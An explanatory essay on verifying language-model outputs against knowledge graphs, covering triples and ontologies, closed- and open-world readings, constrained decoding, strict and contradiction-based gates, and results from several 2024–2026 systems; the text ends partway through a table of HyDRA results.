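# Checking neural model outputs against a knowledge graph: designs, guarantees and failures

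## Knowledge graphs and what it means to check a model against one

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities (people, places, teams, years) and its edges are named relations between them. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a tutorial by Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its current popularity to Google, which announced a product called the Knowledge Graph in 2012. Some graphs are public, such as Wikidata, which volunteers build, and DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Companies keep private ones for search, recommendation and risk assessment.

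Large language models write fluently about the same people and places, but they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Checking a model against a knowledge graph means turning its output into statements of the kind the graph holds and looking them up before anyone relies on the text. *LogosKG* (2026), a paper on fast graph search, lists six such projects from 2023 to 2025 and attributes them to the problem of hallucination.

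### A graph of four facts

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single statement made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A small example comes from Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, who start from a quiz question: when did the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last win the World Series, the championship of American baseball? Four triples are enough to work with:

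- Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants
- San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2010
- San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2012
- San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2014

The arrows matter. Read the first triple backwards and a baseball club becomes the mascot of a seal.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the best-known format for knowledge graphs, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples. To assert a triple is to claim that a relation holds between two things. A fact with more than two parts, such as who beat whom in which year, can be expressed only indirectly. The standard also treats every graph as a static snapshot, so adding or removing one triple produces a different graph. A check therefore applies to the graph as it stood at a particular moment,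 whether the system keeps a stored copy or queries a live graph each time.

Most graphs come with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines their classes and relations and the rules that govern them. An ontology is largely a matter of convention. Hogan and colleagues describe two ontologies for events, one of which allows an event a single venue and the other several, so the Olympics count as an event only under the second. Suppose the ontology for the example graph has the classes Mascot, Team and Year and the two relations above, and the graph also has nodes for other clubs, including the Los Angeles Dodgers. Assume two rules as well: a mascot belongs to at most one team, and different club names stand for different clubs.

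A checker needs that last rule because the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the most widely adopted language for writing ontologies, allows two names to refer to one thing. If an OWL reasoner is given the one-team rule and triples saying that Lou Seal is the mascot of both the Giants and the Dodgers, it will infer that the Giants and the Dodgers are the same club. The triples produce a contradiction only if someone has also stated that the two clubs are different.

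Rules also yield facts that nobody entered. If the ontology declares "has mascot" to be the inverse of "mascot of", the graph entails that the Giants have Lou Seal as their mascot. One graph entails another if every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. A graph is inconsistent if no possible arrangement of the world makes it true.

### From an answer to a result

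Suppose a user asks about Lou Seal's team and a model replies: "Lou Seal is the mascot of the Giants. They won the World Series in 2014 and again in 2016." Most checkers handle such a reply in roughly the same steps.

The first step is to split the text into claims, each a single statement that could be true or false. Here there are three: the mascot, the 2014 win and the 2016 win. A language model often does the splitting. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when language models should use outside tools, prompts a model to list every distinct checkable claim, break up compound sentences, add nothing new, and favor recall over precision, accepting some superfluous claims to avoid missing any. The model returns each claim with the text it came from, which makes it easier to remove incorrect wording later. Checking each claim also catches errors that a check of the final answer misses.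 Li and Song point out that a model can reach the right year even if an intermediate step names the wrong team.

The next step is entity linking, which matches each name in the text to the right node. "Giants" could mean the baseball club in San Francisco or the football team in New York, and the system must also work out whom "they" refers to. Hogan and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a node called Santiago, which might be a city in Chile, Cuba or Spain, or an indie rock band. Here, the references to mascots and the World Series show that "Giants" means the baseball club, but linking sometimes goes wrong, as does the splitting step before it.

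The claim's wording must then be matched to a relation in the graph. "Won the World Series in" has to become "won World Series of", with the club as subject and the year as object. A model that writes its own graph query may invent a relation name that the graph does not have. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to models not knowing a particular graph's vocabulary. Its checker instead fetches every triple that contains a linked node, so that every candidate relation exists in the graph, and then has a model select the triples relevant to the claim.

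Once the nodes and relation are fixed, the query only has to check whether the graph contains or entails the triple that joins the Giants to 2016. Some claims need a chain of triples. For example, "Lou Seal's team won in 2014" takes two steps, from mascot to club and from club to year. On a large graph, searching everything within a few steps of a node can take a long time.

The query returns a result for each claim, and a component called a gate uses these results to decide what happens to the output. The gate can release the answer, block it, correct it, send the system back to search again, or abstain, which means giving the user no answer on that point. In the example, the first two claims match triples and the third does not. One gate might cut "and again in 2016" and release the rest. Another might block the whole reply, or first check a second source for the 2016 claim.

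A result can be one of four things, on the scheme that Li and Song set out:

| Claim | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants | Supported | The triple is in the graph |
| Lou Seal is the mascot of the Los Angeles Dodgers | Contradicted | It conflicts with the stored triple and the one-team rule |
| The Giants won the World Series in 2016 | Unsupported | The vocabulary exists, but there is no such triple and nothing that rules it out |
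| Lou Seal is popular with children | Out of schema | The graph has no relation for popularity |

These results describe the evidence for a claim, not whether it is true. A supported claim can be false if the graph is wrong. An unsupported claim may be a fact that nobody has entered yet or something the model made up, and the check gives the same result for both. A wider search might find the missing triple for an unsupported claim, but it cannot find one for an out-of-schema claim, because the graph's schema cannot express it.

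Some checkers do not distinguish all four. DARE, from Li and colleagues, returns only "supported" or "refuted", so it must give one of those labels even to a claim the graph has no information about.

### Why not ask the model

Asking the model whether its answer was right would take less work than checking a graph, but the model may have the same gaps when judging an answer as when writing it. If it has mistakenly learned of a Giants win in 2016, it is liable to confirm that win when asked. DARE gives some indirect evidence of how lenient such a judge can be. After fetching triples, the system has a language model generate arguments that they support the claim and that they refute it, with a score between 0 and 1 for each side. If the best scores for the two sides differ by at least 0.5, the model gives a verdict; otherwise the search widens to neighbouring nodes, for up to five rounds.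 When Li and colleagues removed the opposing argument, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, and the model leaned heavily towards "supported". The claims came from a benchmark, so the experiment shows a bias in judging but doesn't test how the model judges its own mistakes. Still, a model that overrates support for claims from elsewhere seems unlikely to be stricter with its own.

A knowledge graph supplies facts from outside the model. In *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024) note that a reader can also trace a supported claim back to a particular triple, and that an editor can change that triple without retraining the model. They describe KGR, a system that drafts an answer, extracts its claims, checks them against a graph and patches the text, with a language model performing all five stages. They doubt that pipelines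 of this kind will prove robust, and they ask researchers to report the error rate of each stage separately. Their doubt is fair, because the language model still has to interpret the facts it gets from the graph.

### What a missing triple means

If a careless edit deletes the 2014 triple from the example graph, or a failed search misses it, the checker finds nothing on the claim that the Giants won the World Series in 2014, even though the claim is true. What the checker should conclude depends on which convention applies, and the triples alone do not determine that.

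The classic account is Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a technical report that became a book chapter the following year. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database does not state or entail is false. Under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Reiter's case for the closed reading is an airline's database. The airline lists all its flights, so if there is no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one may conclude that it does not. In symbols, closed-world reasoning replaces the database $DB$ with

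$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

where $P$ is a relation and $c$ the things it might join. Whenever the database cannot prove a simple statement, the denial of that statement goes in. With the 2014 triple gone, the graph cannot prove the 2014 win, so the closed reading adds its denial and the claim comes out false. The open reading adds nothing, and the claim stays unknown.

The closed reading saves people from having to record negative facts. Reiter imagines a school with four teachers, three students and four entries for who teaches whom. If someone asks who does not teach student B, the open reading returns nobody, because no entry denies anything. To get the expected answer, two of the teachers, someone would have to add eight negative facts. The closed reading infers those facts, but it assumes complete knowledge of the domain, as Reiter says explicitly. It can also produce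 contradictions when a database contains either-or statements, though not when it contains only plain triples. If a database records only that the Giants won "in 2012 or in 2013", it can prove neither year, so the closed reading denies both and contradicts the record.

Imielinski's (1999) review of Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases*, published under the same title, calls the open-world and closed-world readings equally reasonable. They may be as general conventions, but they don't seem so for a large public graph. Hogan and colleagues recommend the open world as the default for diverse, incomplete data, and OWL adopts it. They also describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats chosen parts of a graph as complete and leaves the rest open. A tourism board that knows it has entered every flight can then answer "no" when asked about a flight that isn't in the graph,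 without claiming to know every restaurant.

The quiz question needs a compromise of this kind. Saying that the Giants *last* won in 2014 implies that they have not won since, which none of the four triples records. Under an open-world reading, the full example graph supports "won in 2014" but not "last won in 2014", unless someone confirms that the list of wins is complete.

A checker can block a true claim (a false rejection) or release a false one (a false acceptance). With the 2014 triple missing, the graph provides no way to tell the 2014 claim from the 2016 claim. A checker that blocks both wrongly rejects the 2014 claim, and one that releases both wrongly accepts the 2016 claim. Li and Song prove that no rule for keeping or rejecting claims can avoid both errors in general if it uses only the observed evidence. The checker can put off the choice by abstaining, which leaves the question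 unanswered, or by searching again, which slows the reply.

Designers disagree about which of these errors to tolerate because they hold four different views of what a check should do. A strict gate releases only what the graph contains or entails. A contradiction check blocks a claim only if it conflicts with the graph or its ontology. A soft check treats the graph as evidence that raises or lowers confidence in an output, but the graph alone cannot rule an output out. The fourth view treats the graph as one fallible source among several, so when an output conflicts with the graph, either could be wrong.

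## Passing only what the graph contains

A strict gate blocks the claim that the Giants won the World Series in 2016 because the graph doesn't support it, even if nothing in the graph contradicts it.

One reason for such a strict rule is that some mistakes do serious harm. Suppose a hospital keeps a graph of drug interactions that its pharmacists have reviewed entry by entry, and a model tells a doctor that two drugs are safe together. If the graph doesn't support that claim, the checker rejects it, even though it might be true. The doctor can still look it up elsewhere, but a patient who takes a dangerous combination may not recover. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that neural systems need symbolic checkers wherever rules are strict, and they point out that even 99.9 percent accuracy doesn't tell anyone whether a particular answer is correct. A check gives a result for each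 answer. The graph is a reasonable standard because, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, people have usually verified the facts in it.

The argument for passing only what the graph contains is strongest, and hard to fault, where experts curate the facts, a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, and someone else can answer the questions the gate blocks. Some builders enforce the rule while the model is writing, so that it cannot state anything outside the graph, and others let the model write freely and check the result.

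### Constraining the model as it writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding rules out some of those tokens before the system picks one.

Luo and colleagues applied this to paths through a knowledge graph in a method they called graph-constrained reasoning (GCR). Earlier systems fetched facts from a graph and put them in the prompt, which does not stop the model from generating claims that are not in the graph. An analysis that Luo and colleagues cite found that RoG, one of the best of these systems, had a 33 percent rate of hallucination errors when reasoning over a graph.

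Take the quiz question about when Lou Seal's team last won. GCR first links "Lou Seal" to its node and collects every path that starts there, up to a fixed number of steps. The main experiments used two. The example graph yields four paths:

- Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants
- Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2010
- Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2012
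- Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2014

The system then writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores the token sequences in a prefix tree (trie), where sequences that begin alike share a branch until they differ. All four paths share a branch as far as the Giants. If the tokenizer splits a year after its third digit, three of them also share "201" before branching to "0", "2" and "4".

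Next the model writes a path of its own, and the tree limits its choices. For each candidate token $w_i$, the system multiplies the model's probability by

$$C(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1 \dots w_i \text{ begins a stored path} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model has reached "won World Series of → 201" and gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3, 2 a probability of 0.15 and 0 a probability of 0.05. Without a constraint, it would probably write 2016. No stored path continues with a 6, so the probability of 6 drops to zero and 4 becomes the most likely digit. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), a paper on making such trees fast, explains that in practice programmers set the logarithm of a forbidden token's probability to minus infinity, and warns that a naive implementation runs very slowly on the chips that serve large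 models.

Once the path is complete, the constraint switches off and the model writes a provisional answer, here "2014". GCR explores many paths in parallel and keeps the ten best path-answer pairs. A larger general-purpose model reads all ten and writes the final answer.

GCR put whole paths in a prefix tree, but the tree itself was not new. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes an earlier use in GENRE, a 2021 entity-linking system that used a tree of tokens to constrain what a model could generate.

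The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes several later variations on the scheme. Decoding on Graph updates the tree while the model is writing. FiDeLiS assesses whether a candidate step is relevant as well as whether it connects, and OntGQA uses the types and relations the ontology permits. Conformal Path Reasoning calibrates a set of paths statistically, assuming that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. The survey adds that none of these checks establishes that a path fits the question.

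### What the constraint changed in tests

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. They counted a question as a hit if at least one correct answer appeared in the output.

| System | WebQSP (simpler questions) | CWQ (more complex questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Best earlier system using a graph | 90.7% | 69.5% |
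| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 75.8% |

The gain is large over a model without a graph and modest over earlier graph systems. Those models are long out of date, so the experiment in which Luo and colleagues removed only the constraint is more useful.

With the constraint on, every correct answer came with a path that exists in the graph. Without it, the share of correct answers with such a path fell to 48.1 percent on CWQ, but the hit rate barely changed. On WebQSP, both fell. A model can answer correctly even when its path is wrong. When asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. On CWQ, which has the harder questions, the constraint improved the stated reasoning but did little for the answers. That improvement is more useful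 to someone who needs an audit trail than to someone who only needs the answer.

The 100 percent figure follows from the design, since a constrained model can only write paths that exist in the graph. It also covers only correctly answered questions, so it excludes the wrong answers that GCR reached through paths in the graph.

GCR is not quite a strict gate by this section's standard, because nothing constrains the general-purpose model that writes the final answer. However, when Luo and colleagues removed that model and used the smaller model's provisional answers, precision on WebQSP (the share of given answers that were correct) fell from 80 to 58 percent. A builder who wanted the full guarantee could keep the general-purpose model and release its answer only if one of the ten paths ends at that answer.

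### Checking after the model has written

The other approach lets the model write what it likes and puts a checker between the model and the user. Kong and colleagues reduce it to one rule:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) \text{ satisfies the constraints } \mathcal{C} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $f$ the neural model, $g$ a conventional solver that always finds a valid answer or proves that none exists, and $\hat{y}$ the output that reaches the user. They recommend the rule when someone can state hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

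The main example is Sudoku. The test puzzles start with 17 to 34 digits filled in, while the training puzzles had 31 to 42. AKOrN, the strongest purely neural model surveyed, gets 89.5 percent of the test puzzles right. The checker passes those grids and sends the remaining 10.5 percent to the solver, so every final grid is valid. In a fuller version, the checker also reports which rule the model broke, for example that two cells in row 3 both hold a 5, and the model gets several more attempts before the solver takes over.

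The model does not control whether the check runs. Kong and colleagues contrast this with giving a language model a checker as an optional tool. The model may answer without calling the tool, or call it and ignore the result, and in either case the system returns an unchecked answer.

Sudoku suits the rule unusually well. Its constraints are complete, so a grid is the solution exactly when it satisfies them all and keeps the given digits, and the solver can always find that solution. A factual graph may offer none of these guarantees, since it can lack true triples and hold false ones. The obvious fallback is to query the graph directly. That works for the quiz question, where a query for the Giants' wins returns 2010, 2012 and 2014. But if the graph has no triples on the subject, the query returns nothing and the system has to abstain.

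The condition that checking an answer takes less work than finding one is also doubtful. Once a system has turned a short factual question into a query, fetching the Giants' wins takes about as much work as checking one of them, though this doesn't hold for long chains of triples. The model mostly contributes by interpreting the question. By Kong and colleagues' own figures, a good solver finishes even the hardest Sudoku puzzles in about 42 microseconds, while the neural model needs around 10 milliseconds. Anyone who starts with the digits already typed in could leave out the neural model. The Sudoku example shows that the rule guarantees valid output, but not that the neural model saves any time.

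Kong and colleagues argue that even when real constraints are messier than Sudoku's, a system can enforce the ones people know and leave the rest to the model. In drug discovery, for instance, it can enforce the rules of chemical bonding and let a neural network estimate toxicity. They call this partial certification and consider it strictly better than none. That seems right, provided users can see which parts the checker covered. The paper asks benchmark designers to record whether each output passed the check, came from the fallback or was returned uncertified.

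### Controlling what enters the store

A strict gate relies entirely on its store, so it matters who can write to it. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that retrieves memories through a prefix tree, which limits the model to concepts the tree contains. When a conversation brings up something new, the model generates a new concept freely and the system adds it to the tree. This makes sense for a memory, but it would be a weak check on facts, because the model's output would be compared with text the model had generated earlier.

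In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to control those writes. Their store holds facts and if-then rules taken from a source such as a contract or a medical record, rather than a general factual graph, and a deterministic program derives answers from them. They worry about a valid derivation from a bad premise. Suppose the store has this rule: if a mascot belongs to a team and the team won in some year, then the mascot's team won in that year. A model that is wrong about a 2016 win could write "Lou Seal's team won in 2016" straight into the store, and the program would return it as an answer.

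CPUNeSy's first defence is to let the model propose only the kinds of fact that no rule can conclude. The gate rejects "Lou Seal's team won in 2016" as a premise because it is the conclusion of a rule, and the system can reach it only by applying that rule. The gate still permits "the Giants won in 2016", so a second checker has to compare that proposal with the source text to stop it.

Before the system releases a derived answer, the gate checks the derivation edge by edge. It confirms that the chain is complete, is not circular and stays within a length limit, and that every step follows from the current store. The system attaches this proof to the answer. If someone later deletes a fact, the system also deletes every saved conclusion that depended on it.

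Li and colleagues prove that if both checkers are sound, each released answer follows from the stored facts and rules. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the checker that reads natural language is sound.

Li and colleagues tested the solver with and without the gate. One test, L1-HARD, has 240 legal questions that take two to four steps, some with a link missing in the middle. Retrieval with a language model got 87.9 percent right, and adding the deterministic solver without the gate raised that to 98.8 percent. The gated system, which also required two separate readings of the text to agree, scored 97.1 percent: it answered 233 questions, all correctly, and withheld answers to the other seven. The difference between the gated and ungated solver scores was not statistically significant.

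Whether that is a good trade depends on prices, and Li and colleagues work out the break-even point. The gated version is the better choice if

$$2c_W > 6c_A + 145{,}422\,c_T$$

where $c_W$ is the cost of a wrong answer, $c_A$ the cost of an abstention and $c_T$ the cost of a token. Leaving the tokens aside, a wrong answer has to cost more than three times as much as no answer. A hospital or a court would probably accept that price at once, and a trivia app would not. The numbers are small, though, and the historical runs enforced the vocabulary restriction only through the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the actual barrier afterwards, by replaying recorded proposals with forbidden conclusions added.

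The check against the source did less well on ContractNLI, a public test about what contracts state. Li and colleagues used the same model readings to compare two checks, one that required two readings to agree and one that also rechecked the source. With the language model DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers passed the agreement check. The recheck stopped 63 of them and let 189 through, and it also stopped 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, it stopped 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. A language model does the rechecking, and it can make the same misreading that produced the error.

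On a set of 1,100 medical calculations, the gate was more precise but let through a much smaller share of answers. It answered 78 percent of the questions with Seed and 67 percent with DeepSeek, and 93 and 95 percent of those answers were right. Li and colleagues then sent the withheld questions to the same language model without certification, which raised the share of all questions answered correctly to about 90 percent for both models. From their figures, the uncertified model got roughly 80 percent of the withheld questions right. This fallback is therefore less trustworthy than the certified answers, whereas Kong and colleagues use a fallback that is more trustworthy than the model. Adding the fallback is useful if the system labels those answers as uncertified, but the system is no longer a strict gate.

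### A signed drug graph

*A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) describes a pharmacology graph that several outside organizations write to. A triple can carry a record of where it came from and a digital signature, which proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

The design has three stages. The first translates a claim into a logical formula, the second looks for triples for and against it, and the third explains the verdict to the user. In the second stage each triple gets a trust score between 0 and 1, the weighted average of five signals:

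- whether it has a valid signature
- the reputation of its source
- how recent it is
- how complete its record of origin is
- how many independent sources confirm it

The system compares the highest-scoring supporting triple with the highest-scoring opposing one. It marks a formula as verified if the supporting triple scores above 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3, and as falsified if the opposing triple does. Any other formula is indeterminate, so a claim with no evidence never passes. Farrugia and Dingli used the highest score rather than a sum or an average so that nobody could sway the verdict by adding many poor triples to the graph.

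For the claim that aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, a signed World Health Organization triple scored 0.765 and an unsigned Wikidata triple scored 0.402. Nothing opposed them, and the claim passed. With five equal weights, an unsigned triple can score as high as 0.8, so a signature isn't necessary. Farrugia and Dingli offer a stricter version for regulated settings that scores every unsigned triple zero.

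Farrugia and Dingli ran 50 medical claims against a graph of 98 triples. The system verified 30, falsified one and returned indeterminate for 19. All 12 claims of the two conditional types came back indeterminate. One example in the paper is that patients with renal failure should not receive drugs that damage the kidneys. The graph held nothing about groups of patients, so the gate could not pass this sensible warning. Farrugia and Dingli regard the many indeterminate results as an intended safety property, and they are right if the gate is meant to pass only what the graph contains.

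The test shows that the design runs, but not how often its verdicts are correct, because the verdicts were not scored against expert judgments. The test also skipped the first stage and used correct formulas supplied by hand. The system found its evidence by comparing the wording of claims and triples for similarity, which is looser than a logical match.

### What the gate guarantees

Graph-constrained decoding guarantees that every path the model completes exists in the version of the graph used to build the tree. The system follows edges in that graph to find paths, then stores them in the tree. At each step, the model can choose only a token that keeps its output a prefix of some stored path, and it can end the path only where a stored path ends. Every completed path is therefore one of the stored paths.

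For a gate that checks finished text, write $G$ for the graph version and $c$ for a claim. If the checker passes a claim only when the graph contains or entails it, any fallback draws on the same graph, and nothing reaches the user by another route, then

$$c \text{ is released} \;\Rightarrow\; G \models c$$

where $\models$ means "entails". The arrow runs one way. The gate may hold back claims that the graph does entail, for instance because a search stopped after two steps.

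This guarantee can fail if the text form of a path doesn't distinguish nodes with the same name, because a path through Santiago in Chile could then pass as one through Santiago in Cuba. It can also fail if the trees are out of date. Luo and colleagues suggest saving the trees for frequent questions and discarding the least used, so a popular tree could stay in use after the graph is corrected. A builder would also need to rebuild trees whenever the graph changes, much as CPUNeSy deletes conclusions whose premises have been removed.

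Even when it holds, the guarantee does not extend to truth. If an editor enters a 2016 win by mistake, the gate passes it.

The constraint also doesn't ensure that a path is relevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a real path through the offices she had held and answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane. Irrelevant paths can reduce accuracy severely. When Luo and colleagues applied the constraint to an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with ChatGPT writing the final answers, the hit rate on WebQSP was 28 percent, compared with 59 percent for ChatGPT without a graph. After they trained the same Llama model to pick useful paths, the rate rose to 93 percent. The constraint was in force both times, so the whole improvement came from the training.

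A released answer may also be incomplete. Each of the three paths to a year in the example graph is valid, so the constraint would let the model answer the quiz question with 2010 as readily as with 2014. Questions with many correct answers are also a problem. On WebQSP, GCR's F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers, was 83.5 for questions with five to nine correct answers and 63.2 for those with ten or more. GCR keeps only ten paths, which probably accounts for some of that drop.

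The remaining gap in every gate that has to turn sentences into formal statements is that the translation can be wrong. Farrugia and Dingli tested their translation stage separately, on the same 50 medical claims. Every formula it produced was well formed, but only 42 percent matched the reference formula exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.80 overall and 0.48 for the six claims about drug interactions. It turned "Propranolol is a beta-blocker", a statement about one drug, into a general rule about everything that is a propranolol. When a formula misstates a sentence, the gate's guarantee applies to the formula and not to the sentence the user reads.

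## Blocking only what contradicts the graph

No factual graph holds every true statement about its subject, so a missing triple is weak evidence against a claim, much weaker than a conflicting triple. A contradiction check therefore blocks the claim that Lou Seal is the Dodgers' mascot, which conflicts with the example graph, but releases the claim that the Giants won the World Series in 2016, because nothing in the graph conflicts with it.

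Blocking only answers that contradict the graph makes most sense for a general assistant. People ask it about thousands of subjects that its graph barely covers, and requiring the graph to support every answer would block most of its true answers on them.

### What can produce a conflict

To run the check, a system adds the claim's triple to a copy of the graph and looks for a conflict. Plain triples only assert things, so no two of them conflict until someone adds a rule or a denial. Five kinds are common:

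| Kind of statement | Example | False claim it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint classes | Nothing is both a mascot and a team | Lou Seal is a team |
| Domain or range | Only teams win the World Series | Lou Seal won the World Series in 2014 |
| Single-valued relation | A person has one city of birth | A player born in Mobile was born in Tampa |
| Date order | Birth comes before a first contract | A player born in 1985 signed in 1980 |
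| Explicit negative | The Giants did not win in 2016 | The Giants won in 2016 |

Two W3C standards, the Web Ontology Language (OWL) and the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), let programs apply such rules. An OWL reasoner derives what follows from the graph and the ontology, and reports if the two are inconsistent. SHACL users write "shapes", which list conditions that certain nodes must meet, and a validator reports every node that fails a condition. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft, and the latest official recommendation dates from 2017.

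OWL and SHACL treat domain and range rules differently. A domain rule gives the class of a relation's subject, and a range rule gives the class of its object. If "won World Series of" has the domain Team, an OWL reasoner given "Lou Seal won the World Series in 2014" will infer that Lou Seal is a team. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also declares Mascot and Team disjoint. A SHACL validator reports a violation because the graph doesn't list Lou Seal as a team. It would report the same violation for a real team whose class was missing from the graph.

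A builder who wants to block only conflicts therefore has to choose SHACL rules carefully. Some rules, including required classes and minimum counts, fail on missing data, so a gate that enforces them can block an output just because the graph is incomplete. One way to sort the rules is to ask whether adding triples could clear the violation. Adding triples can supply a missing class or value, but it can't remove a second birthplace.

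SHACL can check the order of dates with a rule that every value of one relation must be less than every value of another. OWL has no standard way to compare two dates of the same entity. The SHACL rule is also violated when a validator cannot compare the values, so a bare year in one triple and a full date in another may block a true claim.

Both languages can express denials, but few people would want to enter them one by one, since even Reiter's tiny school needed eight. A positive triple combined with a rule can often refute a claim without an explicit denial. For example, suppose the graph records that the Chicago Cubs won the World Series in 2016, and also contains a rule that each year has one winner and a statement that the Cubs and the Giants are different clubs. The check can then refute the claim that the Giants won in 2016.

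### Two birthplaces

Take JaMarcus Russell, the footballer whose birthplace a model wrongly gave as Tampa in Luo and colleagues' tests. Suppose the graph says Mobile, the ontology makes "born in" single-valued, and the system adds the model's triple:

- JaMarcus Russell → born in → Mobile
- JaMarcus Russell → born in → Tampa

As with Lou Seal's two clubs, an OWL reasoner infers that Mobile and Tampa are two names for one city. This doesn't contradict the graph, so the gate releases the claim. If the system also kept the triple, the reasoner would apply every fact about either city to the other and infer, for example, that Tampa is in Alabama.

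The reasoner finds a contradiction once someone declares that Mobile and Tampa are different. OWL lets a builder declare a whole list of names mutually different in one statement. Declaring that Alabama and Florida differ also lets the reasoner find the contradiction if each city lies in only one state, because merging Mobile, in Alabama, with Tampa, in Florida, merges the two states. Birth dates need no such declaration, because two different dates are already different values.

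A SHACL validator counts nodes, so if a shape allows at most one value for "born in" and the validator finds two, it reports a violation without checking whether both names refer to the same place.

| Values of "born in" | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile and Tampa, with no statement that they differ | Infers one city, so the claim passes | Reports a violation |
| Mobile and Tampa, declared different | Finds a contradiction | Reports a violation |
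| Two nodes that both stand for Mobile | Infers one city, correctly | Reports a violation, so a true claim fails |

SHACL is the better fit for a graph whose editors keep one node per thing. OWL is safer for a graph merged from several sources that still contains duplicates, provided the builder adds the statements of difference. SHACL processors may reason over inferred triples, but W3C doesn't require them to. Neither check shows which birthplace is wrong, and the gate blocks the model's version because its builder has decided to trust the graph.

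### What a block proves

Write $G$ for the triples in the graph, $R$ for the rules and $c$ for the claim. The logic behind a contradiction check is

$$G \cup R \cup \{c\} \text{ is inconsistent} \;\Rightarrow\; G \cup R \models \neg c$$

If adding the claim makes a consistent graph inconsistent, the graph and its rules entail that the claim is false. So every blocked claim is false if the stored facts and the rules are true and the system has translated the sentence correctly. A strict gate's guarantee applies instead to the claims it releases. A SHACL violation can also show that a claim is false, but only if the shape states a true rule and each thing has a single node.

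The rules need as much care as the facts. Suppose the graph uses "born in" for both cities and states, and records that Russell was born in Mobile. The rule "a person has one birthplace" would then block the true claim that Russell was born in Alabama. The table of rules above therefore uses "city of birth".

The drawback is that a false claim passes if it breaks no rule. Without the Cubs triple, the 2016 claim passes, and so does any claim that the graph has no vocabulary for. Complete inventions are especially likely to pass. If a model makes up a baseball player, the graph has no triples about him, so most of what the model writes about his career will conflict with nothing. A contradiction check is therefore weakest on obscure subjects, where the graph has the least to compare with the answer. It is a sensible way to catch some errors without blocking many true answers, but the answers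 it passes shouldn't be labelled "verified".

Amazon sells a check built on similar logic, but it uses a company's rules instead of a graph of facts. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how a customer uploads a document, such as a benefits policy, and the service extracts formal rules and variables from it. Language models translate each question and answer into those variables, and a logical procedure looks for a proof that the answer contradicts the rules. The service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's application decides what to do. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture, so if the policy has no variable for forged notes, the service may pass a student's plan to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*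 (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99 percent figure. That figure is the company's own best case, and it doesn't measure how many wrong responses get through.

### Rules for graphs that models write

Many published systems apply conflict rules earlier, while a language model is turning documents into a graph, and treat each triple the model proposes as a claim to check. *HyDRA* (Kaiser, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues, July 2025) presents a system that applies "contracts" to each stage of this process. In software engineering, contracts are conditions that must hold before and after a step.

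HyDRA starts from a short description of a field. A language model invents groups of people interested in the field, writes the questions they would want answered, and drafts an ontology from those questions. The contract for the ontology forbids duplicate classes and circular hierarchies, and requires a single top class. The model then reads the documents in chunks and proposes triples. The contract for triples permits only relations and classes that the ontology allows. The model may move an entity from "device" to a subclass of device, for example, but not to an unrelated class. If anything fails, the system sends the previous attempt back to the model with a list of violations, and accepts the batch only when no violations remain.

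Kaiser and colleagues tested the graphs on 143 questions about biomedical engineering. They built each graph from the benchmark's own questions and answers and had GPT-4.1 answer using only the graph.

| Model that built the graph | With ontology and contracts | Without ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 95.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.0% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 61.5% | 97.9% |

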